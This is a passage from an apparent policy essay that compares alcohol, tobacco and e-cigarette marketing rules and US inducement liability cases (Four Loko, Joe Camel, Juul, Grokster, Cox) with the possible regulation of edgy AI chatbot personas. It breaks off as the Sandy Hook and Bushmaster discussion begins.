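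In 2025, the panel upheld a complaint about how a beer called O.J Premium Strong presented its strength. According to the Portman Group's *Retail Alert Bulletin issued against O.J Premium Strong Beer* (2025), the packaging repeated the alcohol content in oversized type next to a picture of a muscular man. The panel accepted that a brewer should state strength factually, but found that these cues together presented it as a virtue. It also found that the packaging indirectly encouraged excessive drinking, because the container held 4.4 units of alcohol (a British unit is 10 milliliters of pure alcohol), couldn't be resealed and carried no suggestion to share it. The producer never answered the panel's letters, so the Portman Group asked retailers to stop ordering the beer after December 15, 2025.

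By contrast, the panel dismissed a complaint against two Dead Man's Fingers spirits. Asian Trader's *Complaint against Dead Man’s Fingers products not upheld* describes a tequila whose label highlighted the word "danger" in colored letters and a "Super Spiced" rum with a flaming skull and its 43% strength in red. The panel decided that "super" referred to the spices. It also distinguished the idea of danger from an association with dangerous behavior. Its chair said producers "can be edgy" to appeal to their customers.

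The distinction is fine, and the panel has decided other cases the other way. It upheld a bravado complaint against Dragon Soop Venom, a caffeinated alcoholic drink, because the name and aggressive snake imagery suggested that a person had to be daring to drink it, according to The Drinks Business' *Complaint against Dragon Soop Venom upheld for association with ‘bravado’*. This reasoning treats a skull as decoration but the word "venom" as a dare to drink. Reasonable people could disagree about either product, and a producer can't be sure in advance how the panel will rule, although the group offers free advice.

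Most producers seem to comply. Harpers' *Portman Group finds ‘near universal’ adherence to alcohol advertising standards* (2026) reports an audit of 500 products in which 94% met the code and 5% broke it. The Portman Group says the most common breaches involved appeal to children and irresponsible drinking. The audit checked packaging against the industry's own rules, so it can't show whether the code reduces harm.

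A producer that enjoys defying the code can turn a ruling into publicity. In 2014 the panel found that the packaging of Dead Pony Club, a pale ale from the Scottish brewer BrewDog, encouraged antisocial behavior and rapid drinking (Hospitality & Catering News, 2014). BrewDog's co-founder James Watt responded with a mock apology "for not giving a shit about today's ruling", which The Drum printed in *BrewDog apologises to Portman Group for 'not giving a shit'* (2014). Watt also complained that the industry's double standards protected "gigantic faceless brands" from competition. The complaint served BrewDog's interests, but it is a reasonable worry about any code that the largest sellers pay for.

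### Four Loko

With Four Loko, regulators changed both the product and what its seller said about it. In 2010 its maker, Phusion Projects of Chicago, sold the drink in 23.5-ounce cans, and it contained caffeine and other stimulants. Doctors who treated young people who had drunk it compared a can to about four beers and two Red Bulls, according to KUNC's *Four Loko, 11 Young People and a Busy Emergency Room* (2011).

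The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asked makers of such drinks for safety information in November 2009. On November 17, 2010, it sent warning letters to Phusion and three other companies. Under US law, a company may add a substance to food without the agency's approval only if experts generally recognize that use as safe. The FDA (2010) found no support for the claim that caffeine in these drinks met that standard, so the caffeine was an "unsafe food additive", and the agency threatened to seize the drinks. Its main concern was that caffeine masks the feelings people use to judge how drunk they are.

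Phusion had announced the day before that it would remove the stimulants. It expected to have all the caffeinated cans off the shelves by December 13, according to the FDA's *Update on Caffeinated Alcoholic Beverages* (2010). The agency didn't have to prove that Four Loko had injured anyone, or address its name or advertising. It relied on a rule that requires the seller to show that a product is safe. AI companies in the United States generally don't face such a rule.

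The new recipe still contained a great deal of alcohol. The Federal Trade Commission accused Phusion of understating, rather than exaggerating, the drink's strength by claiming that a can held as much alcohol as one or two regular beers. It also accused the company of claiming that a person could safely drink a can in one sitting. A 23.5-ounce can at 12% contains 2.82 ounces of pure alcohol, or 4.7 standard American servings of 0.6 ounces each.

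The remedy took years and was scaled back. The first proposal would have put a comparison with 4.5 regular beers on the can, according to ABA Journal's *Four Loko Settles FTC Complaint by Changing Can Disclosures, Using Resealable Containers*. After more than 250 public comments, the final order instead required an "Alcohol Facts" panel on the back, along with resealable cans. The FTC (2013) told commenters it had no power to ban Four Loko or limit its size or strength. The Treasury bureau that approves alcohol labels then rejected the panel because its policy had changed. The FTC later approved a revised panel and dropped the requirement for resealable cans.

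In 2014 three companies complained in Britain about the name of Phusion's Four Loko. The Portman panel agreed that "Loko" sounds like the Spanish *loco*, or "crazy", and could suggest irresponsible drinking, as The Drinks Business' *‘Irresponsible’ Four Loko packaging banned* reported. One of the three was Corinthian Brands, whose own Dragon Soop Venom later broke the bravado rule. When Phusion answered a complaint to the ASA about an Instagram post in 2025, it said it deliberately kept its cans below four units, in line with Portman guidance. The American can in the FTC case held about eight units. If Phusion's statement is accurate, a private body with no legal powers influenced how much alcohol went into a can, which the FTC couldn't do.

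### Whether the new recipe reduced injuries

The evidence on injuries is thin for such a famous case. The doctors' report in KUNC's story covered 11 young patients, all from before the recipe changed. A series like that can alert regulators to a danger, but it can't show how often the drink injured people or whether the same patients would have come in after drinking something else.

Boston University's *Young Drinkers of Flavored Alcohol at Risk* describes a larger survey of 1,031 underage drinkers. Those who drank flavored alcohol only in supersized form were more than six times as likely to report alcohol-related injuries as underage drinkers of other types of alcohol, according to California Insider's *Big Drinks Like Four Loko Cause Trouble for Teens* (2015). Can size may well contribute, because few people save half of a can that doesn't reseal. But teenagers who want to get very drunk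 may also choose the biggest can. The same problem arises in judging whether a loose chatbot persona causes harm or attracts users who were already looking for trouble.

Neither study compares injuries before and after 2010, so neither can show what effect removing the caffeine had. Drinkers could also add caffeine themselves, since bars and shops can legally sell energy drinks alongside alcohol. *The Safety of Ingested Caffeine*, a scientific review, reports that mixing the two remained popular among college students. The doctors in KUNC's story believed that Four Loko's marketing had spread the idea of combining them, and that people kept doing so after the caffeine was removed from the drink.

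Reason's *Loco Over Four Loko*, an opinion article, argues that the case against the drink was weak from the start and that alarmed officials and journalists gave it free advertising. Its criticism of the evidence has some merit, but the FDA's worry about masking has held up fairly well, since several laboratory studies in the same review found that people who combine caffeinated drinks with alcohol feel less drunk.

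Removing caffeine also left sellers free to promise intoxication in other ways. Paradis, April and colleagues (2019), in *The Canadian alcopop tragedy should trigger evidence‐informed revisions of federal alcohol regulations*, describe a 14-year-old girl in Quebec who died in 2018 after drinking a product called FCKDUP during her lunch hour. It came in 568-milliliter cans at 11.9% alcohol. The name advertised extreme drunkenness as the point of the product, though her death doesn't show that the name caused anyone to drink more. Paradis and colleagues used the case to argue for broader changes to Canada's federal alcohol rules.

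### Why the alcohol rules are hard to copy for AI

Most of these rules depend on alcohol having a unit of measurement. The FTC could check Phusion's claim by arithmetic, the Portman Group can set a threshold of four units, and the Supreme Court could suggest a cap because the meaning of a cap was clear. Restraint in a chatbot has no such unit, and even refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers frame the test. A stronger beer also contains more of the substance that causes harm, whereas a chatbot that refuses less isn't necessarily more dangerous.

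Regulators can still measure narrower things, such as how often an image editor obeys a plain request to undress someone. They could then require the company to publish the rate or keep it below a limit. That would be roughly like printing the alcohol content for one kind of harm. It wouldn't support a single label for how "strong" a chatbot is overall, and a company could score well on the test while remaining careless about everything else.

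The bravado rule is easier to apply to AI than the strength rule because it doesn't depend on a unit of measurement. The panel judges a product by the overall impression it gives, and it could judge a chatbot the same way. The reasoning in the Dead Man's Fingers case suggests the panel would tolerate a "rebellious streak". It would be more likely to object to "Unhinged", which means nearly the same as *loco*. In the United States, a law with the same rule would run into the First Amendment, because a name like "Unhinged" isn't a false statement. A voluntary industry code would avoid that obstacle, since the First Amendment restricts only the government.

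A voluntary code works only if sellers are willing to follow it or someone can shut out those who aren't. Drinks makers mostly depend on shops and pubs that other companies own, and the Portman Group can ask those shops to stop stocking a drink when its producer ignores the group. Apple's and Google's app stores could play a similar role for AI. But Grok is also available on its own website and on X, which belongs to the same company, and anyone can download Hermes 4 and run it without a retailer. Leading AI companies that agreed to keep a looser rival out of the stores might also face trouble under US competition law.

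OpenAI and its mainstream competitors could probably accept a rule against bravado easily, because they don't sell it. The companies that do would lose their main selling point. Musk has publicly treated complaints about Grok much as Watt treated the Portman Group, and he could use a reprimand from an industry panel that OpenAI helped to fund in his advertising.

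## Tobacco and e-cigarettes: limits on claims and imagery

Researchers know much more about the effects of marketing rules for tobacco than for alcohol. Since the 1990s, American tobacco companies have lost the use of a cartoon mascot, billboards and reassuring words such as "light" and "mild", and researchers have studied how smokers and sellers responded.

### Joe Camel and the unfairness test

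Around 1987, R.J. Reynolds began advertising Camel cigarettes with Joe Camel, a cartoon camel that wore sunglasses and played pool. Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* made the character notorious in 1991. For *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years*, Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues asked 229 children to match logos with pictures of products on a game board. About 30% of the three-year-olds and 91% of the six-year-olds matched Joe Camel with a cigarette. The six-year-olds recognized the camel about as well as the Disney Channel's logo.

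*RJR Nabisco's Cartoon Camel Promotes Camel Cigarettes to Children*, by DiFranza, Richards and colleagues, compared 1,055 high school students with 345 adults. Nearly 98% of the students recognized the cartoon camel, against 72% of the adults. The paper also estimated that Camel's share of smokers under 18 had risen from 0.5% to 33%. That estimate was probably too high, since national surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put the share at 8.1% in 1989 and 13.3% in 1993. Even by the CDC's figures, the brand grew quickly among teenagers.

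Neither study showed that the camel made anyone smoke. A six-year-old can recognize a brand without wanting it, and a teenager who already smokes can switch to Camel from Marlboro. The FTC closed its first inquiry in 1994 for roughly that reason. In May 1997 it changed course and voted 3–2 to bring a case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Joe Camel’ Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says*. It accused Reynolds of an unfair practice, which under federal law must meet three conditions:

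1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury.

The test doesn't require a false statement, so it can cover a mascot or mood that makes no factual claim. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1997), alleged that the Camel campaign led minors to start or continue smoking, causing addiction and disease. The agency argued that minors couldn't reasonably avoid this injury because many don't understand how addictive nicotine is, and it saw no benefit to weigh against the harm. It also cited the company's internal plans to attract "presmokers" and "learning" smokers. After the campaign began, Camel became more popular among smokers under 18 than among adult smokers.

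The two dissenters accepted that smoking harms children but thought the agency hadn't shown that the campaign led more of them to smoke. Azcuenaga (1997), in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga*, repeated the majority's conclusion from 1994 that "the evidence to support that intuition is not there" and found that the new material didn't strengthen the case. Starek (1997), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Roscoe B. Starek, III*, agreed. Their objection was serious because one would expect Camel to be popular among minors whether the cartoon recruited new smokers or only took existing ones from other brands.

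### How the 1998 settlement ended cartoon advertising

Reynolds dropped Joe Camel in July 1997, about six weeks after the complaint. The AP reported that the cigarette industry had already offered to give up the character in talks with state attorneys general. The FTC still wanted an enforceable order, because nothing yet stopped Reynolds from bringing the camel back.

In November 1998, the largest cigarette makers settled lawsuits that 46 states had brought largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and to accept permanent limits on their marketing, including bans on billboards, branded merchandise, and cartoons in advertising, promotion, packaging and labeling. The agreement defines a cartoon by features such as comic exaggeration, superhuman powers, and animals or objects with human traits, so R.J. Reynolds,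 the maker of Camel, couldn't replace Joe Camel with another cartoon animal. It names Joe Camel as a cartoon but exempts drawings that were already on packs in July 1998, which let the company keep its ordinary, four-legged camel.

A legislature that imposed all of these limits would have faced years of First Amendment litigation. But a company can agree to limit its own advertising, and these companies did so because the states' lawsuits threatened them with enormous damages. The FTC dismissed its complaint in January 1999 because the settlement had achieved most of what it wanted, so no judge ever decided whether advertising with a cartoon could be an unfair practice.

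Smoking among high school students then fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003, according to the CDC's national survey. The loss of the cartoon may have helped, but cigarette makers also raised prices by 45 cents a pack right after settling, and the settlement paid for a national campaign against youth smoking. *Cigarette Brand Preference and Pro-Tobacco Advertising Among Middle and High School Students* found that Camel was still among the three brands student smokers used most often from 2012 to 2016. The same three brands led the US market, so by then Camel's popularity among teenagers may have reflected its general popularity.

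### *Lorillard v. Reilly*

Massachusetts joined the settlement but considered it incomplete. In January 1999 the state's attorney general issued regulations on where companies could advertise tobacco and how shops could display and sell it. Tobacco companies sued, and in *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001) the US Supreme Court upheld only the rules on display and sale.

| Massachusetts rule | Products | Result | Main reason |
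|---|---|---|---|
| No outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground, and no indoor advertising below five feet in shops there | Cigarettes | Fell | A federal law on cigarette advertising overrides state rules |
| No outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground | Smokeless tobacco and cigars | Fell | Covered too much advertising to adults |
| No indoor advertising below five feet in shops in the same zones | Smokeless tobacco and cigars | Fell | Did little for children and fitted the aim poorly |
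| Products behind the counter, available only through a salesperson | All three | Stood | Controls access by minors and leaves sellers other ways to communicate |

The outdoor rule for smokeless tobacco and cigars came closest to surviving. The Court accepted that underage use was a real problem and that less exposure to advertising would probably reduce it, so the rule passed the third step of the *Central Hudson* test. It failed the fourth because it was too broad. The companies estimated that it would have banned outdoor advertising in roughly 90% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. It applied to signs of any size, signs inside a shop that were visible from the street, and spoken statements. The Court reasoned that adults may legally buy tobacco and that sellers have a right to tell them about it.

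The Court dismissed the five-foot rule more briskly. Some children are taller than five feet, and the others can look up.

The display rule survived because it regulated how people get the product. A minor can take cigarettes from an open shelf, but a salesperson who has to hand them over can ask for identification. Legislators have repeatedly faced the same distinction between regulating access and regulating advertising. The federal tobacco law of 2009 would have limited most tobacco advertisements to black text on a white background, but a federal appeals court rejected that provision in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012) because it banned harmless pictures along with those that attract children. An American rule against "edgy" imagery for chatbots would probably fail for the same reason unless its drafters could define which images cause harm.

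### "Light" and "mild"

The words "light" and "mild" were easier to ban than a picture because they misled people. Makers of "light" cigarettes punched tiny holes in the filters. When a machine smoked the cigarette, air from the holes diluted the smoke, so the machine recorded less tar. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* explains that people got a different result because many covered the holes with their fingers, and many inhaled more deeply, puffed more often or smoked more cigarettes to get their usual nicotine. The companies had sold these cigarettes to worried smokers as an alternative to quitting, but studies found no significant health benefit.

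In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris USA* that the major tobacco companies had committed fraud for decades. The fraud included promoting "light" cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers compensated for the lower nicotine. Kessler barred the companies from using "light", "mild", "low tar" and similar terms, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in May 2009. A month later Congress passed a law banning such terms, which took effect in 2010. The First Amendment did little to protect the terms because they were misleading.

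The companies had plenty of time to prepare. Philip Morris put notices on packs of Marlboro Lights telling customers that the cigarette would stay the same and that they should ask for Marlboro in the gold pack. "Ultra Lights" became silver. Connolly and Alpert (2014) studied the result in *Has the tobacco industry evaded the FDA's ban on ‘Light’ cigarette descriptors?*, using a company manual for retailers, reports on filter ventilation, sales data and a national survey. The brands with color names now had the ventilation levels that used to define "light" cigarettes, and sales of the former "lights" hadn't changed. About a year after the ban, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% correctly named its pack color.

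*Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* warned that foreign bans on words such as "light" had done little to change smokers' perceptions, partly because makers kept the colors that used to indicate strength. Borland, Fong and colleagues (2008) examined the British ban of 2003 in *What happened to smokers' beliefs about light cigarettes when “light/mild” brand descriptors were banned in the UK?* Fewer British smokers believed in the benefits of "light" cigarettes after the ban and a public information campaign. By 2005 some of that belief had returned, and the overall drop was no greater than in the United States, which hadn't yet banned the words, so the British figures alone would have overstated the ban's success.

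There is less evidence on what smokers did. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a systematic review of product labels, includes two studies of adult smokers before and after national bans. One found no change in how much people smoked or in how many quit. The other found that fewer people smoked "light" cigarettes, but the number smoking regular ones rose by a similar amount. Some smokers may have switched, or they may have smoked the same cigarette under a new name and reported it differently.

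The words influenced choices while they were legal. The same review describes a test in which researchers showed 397 adult smokers two packs of Mayfair, one labeled "Light" and the other "Full flavour", and 62% said they would buy the "Light" pack. That makes the poor results of the bans harder to explain, unless smokers had other ways of getting the same message.

After bans on terms like "light", tobacco companies still had at least two ways to suggest that a cigarette was less harmful. They could use the pack's design, and in several countries they also introduced words like "smooth" and "subtle", according to *The policy implementation playbook*, a review of how tobacco companies respond to regulation. They could also use the cigarette itself. *The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother* examined South Korea, which banned the misleading terms in 2015. Ventilated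 smoke feels less harsh, and smokers take that as a sign that it does less damage. The study therefore recommends banning filter ventilation as well as the terms, which would regulate the cigarette's design along with the claims made about it.

New wording can also reassure smokers as the old wording did. American smokers often believe that "natural" or "organic" cigarettes are less harmful. *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* criticizes the FDA's agreements with Natural American Spirit and Winston because both brands could still advertise "tobacco and water" and benefit from years of "natural" marketing.

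The bans are still worthwhile. Connolly and Alpert surveyed people who mostly remembered the old names, but someone who starts smoking today has never seen a pack marked "Lights". The ban also ended a claim that a court had found fraudulent, which is worth doing even if no one quits. But it changed neither the product nor its reputation. Similarly, if a regulator made an AI company rename its "Unhinged" mode "Red", existing users could still find it easily.

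### Juul

Juul Labs launched its e-cigarette in 2015 with a campaign called "Vaporized", which showed young-looking models against bright colors. The company held launch parties, gave out samples and recruited influencers on social media. Massachusetts later alleged that Juul had also bought ads on children's websites, including Nickelodeon's. In a national survey, the share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019.

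Those dates make it hard to blame the launch campaign alone, because it was over by the end of 2015. Juul also came in sweet flavors, looked like a USB stick and used a form of nicotine that made a strong dose easy to inhale. Teenagers gave it free publicity by posting about it. The campaign may have attracted the brand's first young customers, but the product itself probably attracted many of the later ones.

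Juul agreed in September 2022 to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states and Puerto Rico, and in April 2023 to pay another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia. The 2022 agreement barred it from showing anyone under 35 in its marketing, using cartoons, paying influencers, or advertising in outlets whose audience was less than 85% adult. These terms are much easier to enforce than a general ban on appealing to the young, because anyone can check the age of a model in an ad or a magazine's readership.

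The FDA also tried to limit flavors. Its 2020 enforcement policy prioritized cartridge devices like Juul in flavors such as fruit and candy. Many young users then moved to disposable e-cigarettes such as Elf Bar, which came in the same flavors and fell outside that priority. The agency took this as evidence that flavor was what attracted them. The shift also shows how quickly buyers can get around a rule that covers only one type of device. Youth vaping fell from its 2019 peak, but the FDA estimated that as many as 2.55 million young people still used e-cigarettes in 2022.

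### Making the seller justify the product

The states sued Juul only after millions of teenagers had tried vaping. The tobacco law of 2009 is supposed to prevent this by requiring a company to get the FDA's authorization before it sells a new tobacco product, a category that has included e-cigarettes since 2016. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". To decide that, the agency weighs how many smokers will quit because of the product against how many nonusers, particularly minors, will start.

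For fruit, candy and other flavored e-cigarettes, the FDA also came to expect evidence that the product was better than a tobacco-flavored one at getting adults off cigarettes, to make up for its greater appeal to minors. In *VDX Distro v. FDA*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, called this the "comparative-efficacy standard". Few companies had run the long studies that could provide this evidence.

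In principle, a seller's marketing counts too, because advertising affects who takes up the product. FDA guidance told applicants to submit marketing plans. But The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) explains that the agency received so many applications that it stopped reading the plans for flavored products, reasoning that no plan it had reviewed had overcome the risk to young people. The agency turned down two companies whose flavored liquids included "Jimmy The Juice Man Peachy Strawberry" and "Suicide Bunny Mother's Milk and Cookies", and both companies went to court.

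The companies won in the Fifth Circuit, which held that the FDA had changed its requirements without adequate explanation. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) and sent the case back, without deciding whether it mattered that the FDA had ignored the marketing plans. Even the WLF, a legal foundation that had supported the companies, notes in its summary, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), that the FDA had rejected other applicants after reading nearly identical plans.

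The FDA is understandably impatient with these marketing plans. Any applicant can promise to market responsibly, and the agency had seen young people get hold of flavored products despite sales restrictions. Still, if officials don't read the plans, sellers gain nothing by being careful.

### What has followed *Wages*

In May 2026 the FDA authorized fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for the first time. The pods are made by Glas and are called Gold and Sapphire. The FDA (2026) based its decision mainly on a lock in the device. A buyer has to verify their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone, and the device stops working when it is away from the phone. An app also runs random biometric checks. The FDA also requires Glas to aim its advertising at adults 21 or over and report who saw it.

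The evidence that the fruit flavors themselves help smokers is weak. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) describes an internal memo on a three-month study. Smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to give up cigarettes completely, but mango and blueberry did not do significantly better than tobacco flavor. The FDA did not require Glas to show an added benefit because it expected few minors to get past the lock. That is consistent with weighing risk against benefit, provided the lock works as well with teenagers at home as it did in the company's tests.

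Courts have disagreed about the comparison that the FDA demanded of everyone else. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to a denial in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). Nine days later, in *NicQuid v. FDA*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) threw out the denials of several other companies' products. It ruled that the FDA had in effect written a general rule without first publishing it and inviting comments, as federal law requires. The court pointed to more than 1.2 million denials for flavored products. The agency had authorized 45 of the more than six million e-cigarette products in the applications, including Juul's tobacco and menthol versions.

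The *NicQuid* ruling was about procedure. The companies still can't legally sell the products, and the FDA may adopt the same standard again after public comment, as the companies' own lawyers acknowledge in Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*. But Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the appeals courts are now split. The Fifth Circuit also let NicQuid, which is based elsewhere, sue there alongside a Texas retailer, so other manufacturers can choose the more favorable court.

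On September 28 the FDA (2026) announced that it was considering new rules to replace the current framework, citing the spread of an illegal market among its reasons. Altria (2026), which owns the e-cigarette maker NJOY, complained in a lawsuit that the FDA has a backlog of millions of applications and misses its 180-day legal deadline. For now, FDA policy lets some products stay on sale without full approval, and Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports a legal fight over that policy. An agency that must approve every product before sale needs enough staff to do so on time and the means to keep unapproved products off the market, and the FDA has been short of both.

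### How much better tobacco's harm was measured

By the time Congress banned "light", researchers had tracked deaths among smokers for half a century. They could measure nicotine in blood, and national surveys regularly asked teenagers whether they smoked and which brand. Because of this research, Connolly and Alpert could soon establish that the new names had changed very little. Even with so much data, the FTC's commissioners couldn't agree on whether the Joe Camel cartoon had made more children smoke.

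Nobody has comparable data on chatbot personas. The possible harms range from a humiliating picture to a suicide, and companies rarely publish how many people use a particular mode, so researchers can't turn a count of incidents into a rate. Massachusetts got past the third step in *Lorillard* because it had documented underage tobacco use and had evidence that advertising contributed to it. A state defending limits on a chatbot's image would have little evidence beyond a few well-known cases such as Grok's.

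Pre-market authorization would be even more demanding. The FDA could ask Glas for a switching study because researchers can count how many people give up cigarettes in three months. If an agency told an AI company to justify a rude persona in the same way, they would first have to agree on which outcome to count.

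## Guns, file sharing and drug equipment: liability for promoting unlawful use

Unlike cigarettes, which harm people who use them as the maker intends, many lawful products do most of their harm when a buyer breaks the law with them. The seller usually isn't responsible for that harm. A hardware shop, for example, isn't liable for a burglary committed with a crowbar it sold. But under several branches of American law, a seller who promotes an unlawful use can become liable for it, because the promotion is evidence of the seller's intent. Distributing a product while promoting its unlawful use is called inducement.

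In 1911, the US Supreme Court held a film company liable for promoting an unlawful use of its product, an early film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel without permission and advertised the result to theaters. The Court assumed that the film was legal as a set of photographs and that only showing it infringed the copyright. Kalem was still liable because it "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" that use (quoted in Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The Court contrasted Kalem with a liquor seller who merely suspects that a customer will do something illegal with the liquor. The EU's ban on undressing systems similarly treats promotional material as evidence of a product's purpose.

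### Drug equipment

In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A licensed shop had to pay $150, refuse to sell these goods to minors, and record each buyer's name and address for the police. Flipside, a local shop, sold records and jewelry along with pipes, rolling papers and a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it. Flipside sued, arguing that the ordinance was too vague and restricted speech.

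In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), all eight participating US Supreme Court justices sided with the village. The Court treated "designed" and "marketed" as separate tests.

Whether a product is "designed for use" with drugs depends on the features its manufacturer gave it. A roach clip, which holds the end of a marijuana cigarette, met this test because the police chief had never seen one used for anything else, but an ordinary pipe did not.

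Whether a product is "marketed for use" with drugs depends on how a shop sells it, so the same pipe might need a license in one shop and not in another. Flipside displayed its pipes and colored papers near the magazine *High Times* and a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine*. The Court found this test "transparently clear", because a shop can hardly market goods for a particular use without intending that use.

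Flipside's free speech argument failed because the village hadn't restricted the books and magazines themselves. If a display that encourages illegal drug use counts as speech, it proposes an illegal transaction and so fails the first step of the *Central Hudson* test.

A lower court had worried that police might treat a paper clip displayed next to *Rolling Stone* as drug equipment. The Supreme Court agreed that unfair enforcement was a real risk, because village officials had been confused about which items the ordinance covered. But the village had not yet enforced the ordinance, which clearly covered some of Flipside's goods. The Court therefore upheld the standard without establishing that police and courts could apply it fairly to doubtful cases.

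The village didn't have to prove that any customer had used drugs, because it regulated the sale itself. That makes this kind of rule easy to enforce. Congress later passed a federal law against drug equipment that lists advertising and the manner of display among the evidence a court may consider. Many shops responded by labeling their water pipes "for tobacco use only". A court can disregard such a label, but the label removes the easiest evidence, and regular customers still know what the pipe is for.

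### File sharing and the *Grokster* rule

Makers of copying equipment had a strong defense for two decades. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that Sony wasn't liable for what people copied with its videocassette recorders. Sony only had to show that the recorders were capable of "commercially significant noninfringing uses", and most owners used theirs to watch a program later, which the Court considered fair use. Sony's advertisements encouraged people to record favorite shows and "build a library", but neither activity was necessarily illegal.

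Two software companies, Grokster and StreamCast, tried to rely on that defense. They gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. Users had downloaded the software more than 100 million times, and a statistician hired by the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The lower courts sided with the software companies because people could also use the programs lawfully, for example to share Shakespeare's works.

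In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The distributor must have shown that object through clear expression or other active steps. Knowing that customers will infringe isn't enough, and neither is giving them ordinary technical support.

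The Court relied on three kinds of evidence:

1. **Known demand for infringement.** Both companies went after former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had forced to shut down. One advertisement that StreamCast drafted pointed out that a court might close Napster and asked, "What will you do to get around it?"
2. **No filters.** Neither company tried to develop tools to reduce infringement. StreamCast also turned down another company's offer to help monitor it.
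3. **Revenue from heavy use.** Both companies sold advertising that appeared while people used the software, so more copying meant more money.

The missing filters counted only because there was other evidence of intent. In a footnote, the Court explained that a company isn't liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product has substantial lawful uses. Otherwise the maker of almost any general-purpose device would have to police its customers, and the protection that *Sony* gave to new technology would mean little. The advertising revenue alone would not have proved intent either.

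StreamCast may never have published the advertisement about Napster. The Court said this didn't matter, because the message was useful mainly as proof of the company's purpose. StreamCast's chief technology officer supplied more proof when the company launched an earlier program, saying, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", and describing this as a way to get into the news. AI companies that court outrage for publicity could create similar evidence against themselves if they put that strategy in writing.

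### What *Cox* changed

Lower courts had also long applied a broader rule, under which a company could be liable if it knew about specific infringement and materially contributed to it, even if it had never promoted it. Record companies used this rule against Cox, an internet provider. Over two years, they sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. In that time, Cox cut off only 32 customers for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

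On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The majority opinion, which seven justices joined, requires proof that the company intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Cox had done neither. It had sent warnings and suspended some accounts, and internet access has many lawful uses.

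Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting the proof to these two routes. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third. Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. Sony lost contact with its recorders once it sold them, but an internet provider can stop serving a customer it knows is infringing. The criticism applies even more strongly to a chatbot company, which processes every request its users make. A developer that releases a model for download is more like Sony.

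*Cox* makes a seller's promotional conduct more important in copyright cases, because knowledge alone is no longer enough for liability. The first rulings since then suggest that AI companies can still lose because of how they promote their products. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese company MiniMax over Hailuo, an image and video generator that it advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". MiniMax's advertisements showed the studios' own superheroes, and it paid Instagram users to promote the service with similar images. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the court let the inducement claim proceed because of this targeted advertising. The slogan alone probably wouldn't have been enough, since it could also appeal to people who want to make films with their own characters.

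A company can also induce infringement without advertising it. Authors accused the chip company Nvidia of giving customers small programs that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. Nvidia replied that its AI toolkit has many legitimate uses, but the court looked only at those programs. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that the court treated advertising as one example of inducement, not a requirement.

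In another case, a photographer had sent X more than 100 requests to remove infringing pictures and allegedly got no response. The court let the claims proceed and distinguished the case from *Cox*, where the defendant had at least tried to discourage infringement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, because ignoring complaints neither induces infringement nor tailors a service to it. All three rulings came at an early stage, when courts assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

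### The Sandy Hook families and Bushmaster

On December 14, 2012, Adam Lanza killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. The estates of nine victims sued Bushmaster's parent company, Remington, along with the rifle's distributor and the shop that sold it. A 2005 federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

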